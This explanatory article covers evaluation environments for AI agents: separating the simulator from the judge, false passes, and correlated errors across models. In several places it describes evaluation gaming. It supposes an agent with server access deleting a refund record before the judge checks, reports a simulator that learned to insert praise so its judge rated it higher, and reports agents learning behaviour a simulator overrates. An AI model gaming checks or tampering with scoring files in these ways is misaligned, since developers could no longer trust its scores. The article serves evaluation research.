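# Separating the simulator and the judge in evaluation environments for AI agents

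## What the simulator and the judge do, and what it means to separate them

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by sending messages or calling tools such as a database query or a payment function. Developers test agents before releasing them. The right next step depends on what happened after the last one, so a list of questions with an answer key is not enough. The test needs a simulator, which responds when the agent acts, and a judge, which decides whether the agent succeeded. Either can be program code, a language model or a person. In many recent test environments, one language model does both jobs, sometimes in a single output, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent scored well because it is good or because the model simulated the world incorrectly.

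### A refund that the policy forbids

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer support and allow refunds for 30 days after delivery. A customer whose kettle arrived 45 days ago asks for her 60 dollars back. The agent has the policy in its instructions, one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. It should look up the order, see the date, decline and explain why, but the software wouldn't stop it from issuing the late refund. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind with retail and airline support agents. Its software enforces some rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, and leaves others, such as baggage allowances, to the agent.

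The environment is everything the agent deals with: the order database, the tools and the customer. An episode is one run, from the customer's opening message to the end of the conversation, and the transcript records every message, tool call and response in it. Each episode is based on a scenario, the written specification of the task. The scenario contains the customer's goal, the starting facts (delivery date, price, policy) and the outcome that counts as success. In this test, success means that the order has no refund on it and the customer knows why. The simulator in this test has two parts, one that responds to tool calls and a user simulator that writes the customer's messages. The judge scores the finished episode. If the developer uses that score to train the agent, the score is also a reward.

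If the order database is a real one, run by code, its contents at the end of the episode are the recorded state, which can differ from what the agent claims. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the user the flight is booked, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent could make the opposite error and tell the customer that no refund is possible after it has already issued one. A judge that read only the closing message would give this episode a false pass, a score of success for an agent that failed the task.

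### The formal picture

Researchers usually describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. The process has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $T$ takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the next state. An observation function $O$ determines what the agent sees of the state, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to what the agent did. In their survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write transitions and observations as probabilities, which suits a simulated customer who may phrase the same request differently on each run.

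In the refund test, the state holds the whole order database and what the customer wants and knows. The agent sees only tool responses and messages, not the state itself, and chooses each action from the history of its actions and observations. Yao and colleagues divide the state into the same two parts. A deterministic Python function updates the database, and random sampling from a language model updates the customer, whose memory consists of an instruction and the conversation. The customer cannot see the agent's tool calls, so she does not know what the agent has really done with her order.

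A finer division comes from Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, who asked a language model to stand in for the code of small text games. They cut each step of the game into three:

$$s^{\text{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\text{act}}(c, s_t, a_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = F_{\text{env}}(c, s^{\text{act}}_{t+1})$$

$$r_{t+1},\, d_{t+1} = F_R(c, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

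Here $c$ is a text that describes the goal and the rules, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. $F_{\text{act}}$ gives the change the action causes. $F_{\text{env}}$ gives the change the world then undergoes on its own. $F_R$ gives the reward $r$ and a flag $d$ that marks whether the game is over. In the paper's example, the player turns on a sink with a cup in it. $F_{\text{act}}$ switches the sink on, and $F_{\text{env}}$ fills the cup.

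Suppose the support agent gives in and calls the refund tool. $F_{\text{act}}$ changes the order to "refunded". $F_{\text{env}}$ covers what follows without further action by the agent: the payment provider moves 60 dollars, and the customer writes back to say thanks. $F_R$ compares all this with the scenario and returns zero. $F_{\text{act}}$ and $F_{\text{env}}$ belong to the simulator, as does the observation function, which the three equations leave out. The reward function $F_R$ belongs to the judge.

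The flag $d$, which marks the end of the episode, does not clearly belong to either the simulator or the judge. Wang, Todd and colleagues group it with the reward, but in conversational tests the simulator often ends the episode. In τ-bench, the simulated customer emits a stop marker, and scoring begins. If the simulated customer gives up too early, the judge scores the conversation as it stands then, perhaps one message before the agent would have explained the policy.

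The equations also show that separating the simulator from the judge does not guarantee a correct score, because one of the inputs to $F_R$ is $s_{t+1}$, which the simulator produced. If the simulator gets a delivery date wrong, the score will be wrong even when the judge applies the 30-day rule correctly.

### Why one program could do both jobs

For years, environments returned the next observation and the reward together, and few people objected. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a toolkit that gave many reinforcement-learning tasks a common interface. The experimenter's program calls the `step` function with an action, and that one call returns an observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a field for additional information. On the surface, this design fully joins the simulator and the judge.

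The simulator and the judge were often separate pieces of code behind a shared interface. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes a package of simulated robotics tasks whose interface also returns observation and reward together. In its tutorial, a many-legged creature has to press a button on the floor with a force within a set range. The physics engine computes the forces, and the button's code counts the physics steps in which its touch sensor reads within that range. A separate reward method divides the count by 25, the number of physics steps in each agent step. The reward method doesn't rely on anyone's account of what happened, because it uses data from the physics engine itself.

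These simulators had flaws too. Tassa and colleagues recommend a visual viewer for cases when an agent finds an "exploit", a flaw in the simulated physics that it can benefit from. But a flaw in code stays the same between runs, so an engineer can rerun the episode, find the relevant line and fix it. Brockman and colleagues raised an environment's version number with every change so that nobody would compare scores from before and after a repair. People could trust these simulators mainly because anyone could inspect the state and the rules did not vary between runs, and much less because the simulator and the judge were separate.

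### What a coded environment costs

Builders gave up some of this comfort because coded environments take a lot of work to write. The standard example is AppWorld, a coded world of everyday apps for testing agents. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, a paper from PayPal, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) cite its reported size as about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, another 40,000 for the benchmark and some 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months of work. That much work is hard to justify for a company whose products change every few weeks. A language model needs only a description of the tools and some facts about the customer's account, and it can even simulate a tool that the company's engineers have not finished. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) has a model produce plausible tool responses with no access to the real system, using the interaction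 so far, the tool specifications, a reference episode and the expected response format.

Cost is a weaker reason for not building a database than it was in 2024, because language models can now write the environments as code. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 database-backed environments, averaging nearly 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools each, for 57.09 dollars per 100 samples. These environments are not equivalent to AppWorld, since the pipeline tolerated errors in up to 10 percent of cases at each stage. Because a generated environment can misbehave, a language model makes the final decision on success, using the results of coded checks. The language model that plays the customer is harder to replace, because no one has a conventional program that can bargain in free text, and the alternative is to pay people.

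### When a language model replaces the code

A language model that simulates the shop's order system can make mistakes about the shop. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds in *EnvSimBench*, and all three can occur in the refund test. In a hallucination, the model invents a fact, such as a delivery date of 12 days ago when its instructions contained none. In a logical inconsistency, parts of one response contradict each other, as when an order has the status "not refunded" and a refunded amount of 60 dollars. In state drift, the model silently loses an earlier change, so a refund the agent issued near the start is missing by the end. An implausible response can also reveal the test and so produce evaluation awareness, which is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested.

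Errors of this kind would be tolerable if they could be checked against a record. Liu and colleagues could do this because they took their cases from coded environments and compared each prediction with what the code did. The seven models they tested were close to perfect when an action should change nothing and much worse when it should change something. They also point out that a model can return the right message to the agent but get the underlying change wrong, so that the agent sees no sign of the error. In a purely simulated shop, predictions can't be checked this way because there is no order table, only the text the model has written so far. If two passages give different delivery dates, there is no record to show which is right.

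Chuang and colleagues try to fill the gap with a proxy state, a structured summary of the database that another language model infers from the transcript after every tool call. The judge can check this summary, but it is still an inference from text. They acknowledge this and use "verifiable" to mean that people can audit the evaluation, without claiming a deterministic ground truth.

### Four kinds of sharing

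If the simulator and the judge are usefully separate, an experimenter should be able to replace one without changing the other. τ-bench passes this test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces its simulated customer with human users on 165 tasks and keeps the agent and the reward function the same, so a change in the score is probably due to the change of customer. A design can fail to separate the two in at least four ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

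The simulator and the judge are most tightly connected in a *shared call*, where one model output contains both the world's response and the verdict. Wang, Todd and colleagues tested this form alongside their three-step split, having the model produce the next state, reward and end flag all at once. In the refund test, the model would write that the refund has gone through, that the customer is delighted and that the agent has succeeded. The verdict would then continue the model's own account, without any outside check of the delivery date.

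Running the simulator and the judge in separate calls still leaves a *shared model* if the same weights serve both. Chuang and colleagues use GPT-5 by default for the simulated customer, the simulated tools, the proxy state and the judges, although they also report runs with a judge from another company. If GPT-5 tends to treat "30 days" as a guideline that a shop may stretch by a few weeks, it may simulate an order system that accepts the kettle and then, in a fresh call, judge the refund correct. In some of their runs, GPT-5 is also the agent under test, so the agent can make the same mistake.

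*Shared evidence* means that the parts draw on the same source of facts, and using a different model for each part does not protect against it. In the PayPal design, the tool simulator, the model that infers the proxy state and the judge all receive the starting facts of the account. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since a judge with a different delivery date from the simulator's would be scoring a different task. It becomes a problem when the source is wrong or incomplete. If the scenario omits the delivery date, the simulator invents one, and the judge has only the invented date in the transcript to go by. Any judge, however capable, would then mistake a late refund for a prompt one.

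The last kind, the *shared machine*, mostly concerns the agent and the judge. They share a machine if they run on one computer and the agent can reach the files that determine the score. A support agent that can only call two tools has little opportunity to tamper with those files. If it had a command line on the server that holds the order table and the scoring script, it could issue the refund, then delete the entry before the judge checks. Wang, Xu and colleagues place an interface between agent and database so that the agent can change records only through the tools, and Yao and colleagues hide the expected outcome from the agent.

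An environment could avoid all four and still be wrong, because one person usually writes the scenario. Suppose the shop's policy also allows refunds on faulty goods for a year. The writer, thinking only of the 30-day rule, adds the detail that the kettle leaks and sets "no refund" as the expected outcome. The simulated customer mentions the leak. An agent that knows the policy refunds her and fails, while an agent that turns her away wrongly passes. The simulator and the judge are consistent with each other in both episodes, and would be even if one were a database and the other a line of code.

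Something close to this has happened in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. According to Anthropic, its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task there after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Yao and colleagues read the 40 failures among 115 retail episodes and traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Their routine for finding bad tasks also relies on failures, since it selects tasks that an agent almost never solves over 40 or more attempts. This procedure will eventually catch an author's mistake that makes a task too hard, but it can miss one that lets a bad agent pass, because it doesn't include reading the passes.

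## One model that both simulates the world and awards the score

Some of the clearest examples of one model acting as both simulator and judge are in training environments, where the score becomes a reward. Training takes a very large number of episodes, and *CM2* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, calls simulation by language models the dominant way to avoid the cost of maintaining real software. Once a language model is answering every tool call, a longer prompt is enough to have it assign the reward too. Two systems from November 2025 use one model for both roles. DreamGym generates the world's response and the reward in a single output, while Simia-RL uses a separate call to the same model for each.

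### DreamGym: next state and reward in one output

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, replace the real environment with what they call an experience model. In their main results, this is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, after further training on recorded episodes from the real environment. Each time the agent acts, the experience model receives the history of states and actions, the task instruction and a few past steps that resemble the current one. It writes out its reasoning and then gives the next state and the reward:

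$$(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) = \mathcal{M}_{\exp}\left(R_t \,\middle|\, \{(s_i, a_i)\}_{i=0}^{t},\ \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k},\ \tau\right)$$

Here $R_t$ is the reasoning, the $d_j$ are the $k$ retrieved examples and $\tau$ is the task. The reward is 1 at the final step of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. A single function replaces the three from the text-game study, $F_{\text{act}}$, $F_{\text{env}}$ and $F_R$, and nothing outside the model checks the state before the model assigns the reward.

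To train the experience model, the researchers start from recorded steps that each contain a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Another language model adds an explanation $R_t^*$ of why the action led to that state and reward. The experience model then learns to imitate these examples by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(R_t^* \mid x_t) + \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid x_t, R_t^*)\right]$$

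where $x_t$ stands for the model's input at step $t$: the current state, the agent's action, the history and the retrieved examples. One term covers the explanation and the other covers the next state. The printed loss has no term for the reward, even though the reward is in the data. Some information about it does get through, because the annotating model is told whether the episode succeeded and its explanations can reflect that. The actual training code may also include the reward in the text of the state. But as printed, the loss doesn't penalise a wrong reward that follows a good explanation.

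The annotation prompt for the shopping tasks also lets judging affect the simulation. It asks the annotating model to consider whether the agent's action is likely to succeed before describing how the environment should respond. That description can include whether a results page should contain the product the agent wants. In a real shop, this depends on the search engine and the stock, but in the examples the experience model learns from, it depends partly on the annotating model's opinion of the agent's query.

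The rewards then influence which tasks the agent sees next, because the experience model also generates new tasks by modifying those where the agent's rewards vary most between attempts. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Chen and colleagues interpret high variance as a sign that a task is feasible but challenging. A task that the model scores at random would also reach 0.25, so the measure doesn't distinguish a hard task from a badly judged one.

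### The forbidden refund in a shared call

Suppose the support agent gives in and refunds the kettle delivered 45 days ago. The shop's real software would pay out, but a correct judge would score the episode 0. An experience model might output that the refund is approved, that 60 dollars are on their way and that the customer is grateful. This is mostly accurate as a simulation, because the real software would send the money. But "approved" also implies that the policy allows the refund, which nothing has checked.

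A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. If the reward comes last, it follows the model's description of an approved refund and a happy customer, which resembles the end of a successful episode. The model can still give a reward of 0 if it mentioned the 30-day rule in its reasoning. Otherwise, it scores the episode from its own description of the outcome, and a false pass is likely.

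A model that represents the policy accurately can produce a false pass too. DreamGym's experience model is meant to return a failure state for an invalid action, so it might treat the forbidden refund as invalid and generate a message saying the system rejected it. The agent tells the customer about the rejection and finishes with no refund on the order. A reward of 1 is correct for the simulated record. But the real shop's software doesn't enforce the rule, so the customer would have received her 60 dollars.

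### Simia-RL: a second call to the same model

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* introduces Simia-RL, which comes from Microsoft and two universities. Its simulator is o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In the customer-service tasks, o4-mini simulates both the tools and the customer from a single prompt. It writes whichever message comes next and adds a marker when the conversation should end. If the reference conversation in the prompt has the data the agent asked for, o4-mini should use it, and otherwise it should generate something reasonable.

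The paper gives an example of what "reasonable" means. An agent requests a customer profile that isn't in the reference conversation. In its reasoning, the simulating model notes that the profile is missing, and it then invents an address, a date of birth, a credit card and a membership level. An invented address would be harmless, but an airline's rules can depend on the membership level, in which case the invented level determines what the agent should do.

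When the episode ends, o4-mini receives the policy and the full transcript in a separate call and is prompted to return a reward of 0 or 1. The prompt includes a warning that fulfilling the customer's request isn't enough if the agent broke the policy. For the refund test, this is an improvement on the shared call. If the transcript has a delivery date 45 days back, o4-mini has both the date and the rule in its input and only has to compare them.

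The improvement disappears if the reference conversation doesn't include the kettle order, because the second call then has only the delivery date that o4-mini invented. If that date is 12 days ago, the refund is valid given the facts the agent saw. But the episode was supposed to test whether the agent can refuse, and an agent that refunds everyone would have earned the same reward.

In Simia-RL's prompts for OfficeBench, which tests work across office applications such as calendars and spreadsheets, the judge depends even more on the simulator. The simulator's prompt has a slot for the task's test data, but the reward prompt has only the interaction history. The judge must therefore rely on the simulator's account of files that the reward prompt could have included.

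Repeated attempts at one task create a further problem, which *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) raises for its own simulated tools: the same call in the same state may return different results. Many training methods, including the one in Simia-RL, run a group of attempts at each task and compare their rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

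$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive. Simia-RL uses 16 attempts. Suppose the agent calls the refund tool in all of them. The simulated system pays out in eight, which earn 0, and rejects the refund in the other eight, which earn 1 once the agent has passed on the rejection. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1 for exactly the same decision. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* reduces this inconsistency by storing earlier calls and responses for the simulator to look up.

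### How well models do each job

In 2024, Wang, Todd and colleagues tested GPT-4 separately on simulating the world and awarding the score, using 31 small text games about everyday science. They sampled 2,954 transitions from more than 76,000 recorded ones, balancing actions that changed something with actions that didn't. When something changed, GPT-4 predicted the complete next state correctly in at most 59.9 percent of cases. It predicted the direct effects of an action correctly in up to 77.1 percent of cases, compared with up to 49.7 percent for changes the world undergoes on its own. Many of the errors involved properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature.

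GPT-4 looked much better as a judge. It correctly predicted the game's progress (the reward, whether the game was over and whether the player had won) in 92.1 percent of cases when the prompt included rules that a language model had written from the game's code. Accuracy was 81.8 percent with rules written by a human expert and 61.5 percent with no rules. A judge needs the scoring rules in its prompt, and their wording seems to matter too.

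The gap between 59.9 and 92.1 percent overstates how much better GPT-4 is at predicting progress than at predicting the full state. A full state lists every object and its properties, while progress is only a few values. The progress figure also combines steps where the score changed with steps where it stayed the same. In addition, GPT-4 received the true next state when it predicted progress. In a joined design, it would have had to work from its own predicted state, which was often wrong.

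Wang, Todd and colleagues conclude with a calculation of what happens over a longer game. If each step is right with probability 0.599 and every error carries forward, the chance that ten steps in a row are all right is

$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1 percent. This is an extrapolation, since GPT-4 started from the true state at every step of the experiment. It assumes that errors are independent and that every step changes something. It also counts any error at all, and a wrong water temperature makes no difference to whether a cup is full. Still, the requirement it implies is demanding: a simulator needs about 99 percent accuracy per step to get through ten steps without an error nine times out of ten.

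More recent tests also reset the state. In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues supply the recorded state before every prediction, so a mistake in one case can't affect another. They note that errors can carry over when a simulator reuses its own outputs, as DreamGym and Simia-RL do.

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, published by the Qwen Team in June 2026, has more current figures. The team ran capable agents on nine established benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. Language models then had to predict those observations from the history and the agent's latest action. The resulting test has 2,170 cases in seven domains, from command lines to phone screens. A judge, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real observation and rates it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The score is the average of these ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, so it isn't comparable to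 GPT-4's percentage of correct states.

The best result was 58.71, from a large model that the Qwen Team had trained specifically as a simulator. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25 without such training. By domain, the best score was 70.10 for tool calls, the domain closest to the refund test, but only 37.82 for web search. Three judge models ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, and all three gave factuality the lowest scores and format and consistency the highest. A judge that has only the transcript could easily miss factual errors in responses that are well formatted and consistent with what came before.

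The comparison with the real observation has its own gaps, which the Qwen Team left on purpose. Content that follows from the agent's actions, such as the result of a computation, has to match exactly. Timestamps and process numbers only need a valid format and range. Content that was in the environment beforehand, such as a file the agent didn't create, only has to be plausible, because the simulator has no access to it. A delivery date that the simulator was never given seems to belong in this last group, so "12 days ago" could get full marks as a simulation of "45 days ago", even though the refund decision depends on the difference.

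The Qwen Team also saw a simulator influence its judge. During training with rewards based on the judge's ratings, the simulator started to insert praise into its observations, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The judge rated these observations higher even though they were no more accurate. The team responded by making the judging prompts stricter and basing a tenth of the reward on coded checks. Using separate models for the simulator and the judge was not enough to prevent the problem.

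### Judging and simulating as different skills

A model that has to both simulate and judge might fail because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't use what it knows when doing both at once. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, designed an experiment to find out which. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, in one call and without written reasoning. They say a decision needs only *evaluation* if the input contains enough information to judge it, and depends on *simulation* if it requires a prediction that the input doesn't contain.

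The cleanest test uses small games in which Jev picks a row and an opponent picks a column at the same time. In one game, row B pays Jev 54, 2 or 83, depending on whether the opponent picks column X, Y or Z, and row C pays 86, 85 or 62. Z pays the opponent the most in every row, so a rational opponent will choose it. Jev's best choice is therefore B, even though C has a much higher average payoff. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79. When the input stated that the opponent would play Z, Jev gave B a probability of 0.96.

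Across 90 games with a misleading average of this kind, the results were as follows.

| What Jev had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choose a row, with no information about the opponent's move | 33% |
| Predict the opponent's move in a separate call | 90% |
| Choose a row, given the correct move | 98% |
| Choose a row, given its own prediction from a separate call | 94% |

In separate calls, Jev could usually make the prediction and could almost always use one. When it had to do both in a single call, its choices were no better than chance. They were about as accurate in games where its separate prediction was right as in games where that prediction was wrong. Telling it to first rule out moves that were bad for the opponent made little difference.

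This supports splitting a shared call into two, as Simia-RL does. But in the same experiment, the split did little to correct a bad prediction. When Jev predicted the wrong move, the second call chose the best reply to that wrong move in 24 of 26 cases. In household tasks that required an unstated step, such as washing a knife before putting it in a drawer, Jev predicted the next step correctly only 33 percent of the time. Passing that prediction to a second call gave 33 percent correct decisions, while passing on the correct step gave 92 percent. The second call usually made the right decision for the input it received, even when that input was wrong, much like the judge that finds a refund valid because of an invented delivery date.

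The finding may not apply to DreamGym, because Yang and colleagues tested one model that writes no reasoning, and tested its choice of actions, not its scoring of finished episodes. DreamGym's experience model does reason before it answers. Without that reasoning, the success rate of the agents it trained fell from 63.9 to 55.8 percent on WebShop, a simulated online store. Reasoning lets a model make the prediction first and judge it afterwards, within the same call. GPT-4's results in the text games suggest a similar difficulty with combined tasks. It missed some changes that the action didn't cause when it had to predict them together with the action's effects, but got them right when it predicted them alone.

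### What agents learn in joined environments

The best argument for joined designs is that agents trained in them score higher on tests that other people built and that use other judges. On τ²-bench, Simia-RL raised the average score of an agent based on Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.0, and that of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1 to 42.8. The gains are small, and the table gives no margins of error.

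Much larger gains came from an earlier stage, in which the agents learned to imitate complete simulated episodes. This stage raised Qwen3-8B's score from 23.8 to 49.3 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 14.7 to 40.1. The pipeline checked its starting examples for task completion, but it checked only the structure of the new episodes, such as whether each tool call named an available tool. Most of Simia's improvement on τ²-bench is therefore evidence that language models can write useful training material, but it provides little evidence about how well o4-mini works as a judge.

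Both papers also compare training in a simulated environment with training in the real one. The figures below are success rates in percent for agents trained with GRPO and tested in the real environment. The agent is Llama-3.1-8B in the first three rows and Qwen2.5-7B in the last two.

| Test | Trained in the real environment | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9 | 66.3 |
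| WebArena (websites) | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| OfficeBench, two applications | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 28.6 | 34.5 |

Chen and colleagues ran the DreamGym comparison with three agent models and two training algorithms, which gave six comparisons per benchmark. Simulated training came close to real training on WebShop, did worse in all six comparisons on ALFWorld and did better in all six on WebArena. The agents trained in simulation had no contact with the real environment during this stage, although the experience model had learned from several thousand recorded episodes or steps. After a further 5,000 steps of real training, they beat agents trained on 80,000 real steps in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. This makes the method attractive for developers whose environments are slow or expensive.

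The WebArena result needs more caution. The paper's discussion mentions success rates above 30 percent there, but its table lists 9.1 to 14.5 percent, and the abstract's "over 30%" makes sense only as a relative improvement. For the Llama agent in the table above, the gain is from 10 solved tasks to 15, out of 165. Part of DreamGym's advantage may also come from problems with training on the real websites. The researchers could run only four servers, and they kept episodes that WebArena's own coded judge had scored incorrectly.

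On OfficeBench, training may have worked better in the simulated environment because it was less realistic. The real software returns short, fixed error messages. In the paper's example, o4-mini explained what was wrong, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan and earned the reward. Such explanations help in training but would make a test too easy, because an agent that needs them would succeed in the simulation and fail with the real software. There is no such comparison between simulated and real environments for τ²-bench, where even the standard environment requires a simulated customer.

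A reward can be useful for training without being accurate as a score. In GRPO with graded rewards, if a judge adds 0.3 to every reward in a group, the mean also rises by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. The agent learns as much as it would from a perfect judge, but its reported average is 0.3 too high. Training needs rewards that rank attempts correctly often enough. A developer who wants to know whether the support agent is ready for customers also needs the average score to be accurate, and false passes raise it even when the ranking is still correct. The ranking may also get worse during training, because the agent can learn which behaviour the model overrates.

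Chen and colleagues do offer a mathematical bound on the difference between an agent's expected reward in the real environment, $J$, and in the simulated one, $\hat{J}$:

$$|J - \hat{J}| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for any state and action, $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1, the bound allows a difference of 1.8 for a transition error of 1 percent. Because an episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing in this case. If the model reliably gives the wrong verdict in even one situation, $\varepsilon_R$ is 1 and the first term is 10. The researchers write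 that both errors can be very small in practice, but they don't report a measurement of either.

One could test the score directly by having the joined model score finished episodes from a real environment and counting how often its scores match the real ones. Neither paper reports this. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 simulated episodes for consistency, diversity, informativeness and hallucination, but not for whether the reward was right.

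The gains don't depend on having one model do both jobs, either. One experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* pairs a simulator with a separate written checklist for each task, which describes the conditions that should hold at the end. Training in 4,000 of these simulated environments raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one outside benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the simulator, the same agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8. Because the checklists were separate, the Qwen Team could replace the simulator and see how much of the improvement came from the simulator itself.

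## How errors shared by simulator and judge distort a score

A judge that does well on ordinary transcripts can still miss most of the simulator's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. The effect on the score depends on three quantities, and a short calculation shows it can be large enough to rank the worse agent first.

### From a simulator's mistake to a false pass

Suppose the agent in the refund test fails by issuing the late refund. The simulated order system may respond accurately, or it may wrongly report that the order is within the 30-day window and the refund is valid. If the simulator makes this mistake, the judge may notice the error or pass the episode.

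Let $F$ be the number of episodes the agent truly failed. Let $e$ be the share of these in which the simulator wrongly reports success, and $m$ the share of those wrong reports that the judge misses. Then

$$\text{false passes} = F \times e \times m$$

and an agent with $S$ true successes gets a reported score of $R = S + Fem$. The formula ignores some other errors. A judge can also pass a failure that the simulator reported accurately, and either part can make a real success look like a failure.

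In an invented example, agent A truly succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes, with $e = 0.1$, and agent B in 55, with $e = 0.4$. A judge with $m = 0.25$ adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 false pass to A's score and 45 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 4.5 to B's. The reported scores are 61.0 and 59.5, so A is still ahead. A judge that shares the simulator's errors might have $m = 0.9$. It adds 3.6 false passes to A's score and 16.2 to B's, so the scores become 63.6 and 71.2 and B looks much better. A's score is $60 + 4m$ and B's is $55 + 18m$, so B ranks above A once $m$ exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36.

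The relevant miss rate is how often the judge misses a failure *given that the simulator has made a mistake*, which can be very different from its average miss rate. Suppose the judge with $m = 0.9$ makes no mistakes when the simulator is accurate. It then misses 3.6 of agent A's 40 failures, and a developer who checked it on those episodes would conclude that it catches 91 percent of failures. It would look even better on transcripts from a coded environment, which contain few or no simulator errors.

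A judge's average accuracy is a good guide to how well it ranks agents when the environment is reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 judge variants on phone tasks and finds a correlation of 0.87 between a judge's balanced accuracy and how faithfully it ranks the agents. But those judges could look at screenshots of the apps, so they did not depend on a language model's account of what the apps did.

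### When the bias cancels between agents

The difference between two reported scores is

$$R_A - R_B = (S_A - S_B) + (F_A e_A m_A - F_B e_B m_B)$$

The bias cancels exactly only if both agents collect the same number of false passes. Equal rates are not quite enough, because the agent that fails more often has more failures that can turn into false passes. If both agents run the same number of episodes with the same $e$ and $m$, the equation becomes

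$$R_A - R_B = (1 - em)(S_A - S_B)$$

The better agent stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. With $e = 0.4$ and $m = 0.9$, a true lead of 5 episodes becomes 3.2, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

The ranking can flip only if $e$ or $m$ differs between the agents, which is plausible for several reasons. When an agent confidently announces success, a language-model simulator has more text claiming success to base its output on. The simulator may also treat agents differently. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to favour one agent. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, and none of three existing evaluation suites detected it. Training can also raise $e$ if the agent learns behaviour that the simulator wrongly treats as success.

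### Two reasons why a judge repeats the simulator's mistake

A judge that shares a model with the simulator may accept the simulator's lax reading of the 30-day rule even when the judge has the correct delivery date.

When the simulator and judge share evidence, an invented delivery date misleads the judge whichever model it is. The transcript can be word-for-word identical to one in which the kettle really did arrive on that date, so if the judge correctly passes 97 percent of genuine refunds of this kind, it will also pass 97 percent of the false ones. A more accurate judge is slightly worse here because it passes more of the false refunds.

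Both causes can be put into one formula. Let $q$ be the share of simulator errors that nobody could detect from the judge's input, and $w$ the rate at which the judge misses the detectable ones. If it misses all the undetectable errors, then

$$m = q + (1 - q)\,w$$

Using a different model for the judge can lower $w$. Giving the judge facts from outside the simulator, such as the true delivery date, lowers $q$. With $q = 0.6$ and $w = 0.75$, the formula gives $m = 0.9$, as in the earlier example. Suppose a different model would have $w = 0.25$ and outside facts would reduce $q$ to zero. The two agents would then score as follows.

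| Judge | $m$ | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, transcript only | 0.90 | 63.6 | 71.2 |
| Different model, transcript only | 0.70 | 62.8 | 67.6 |
| Same model, with outside facts | 0.75 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| Different model, with outside facts | 0.25 | 61.0 | 59.5 |

In this example, agent A regains the lead only when both changes are made. The third row is probably too pessimistic, since a judge that has the true date should also miss fewer of the errors it could already detect. The second row depends on how much mistakes differ between models.

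### How alike the mistakes of different models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

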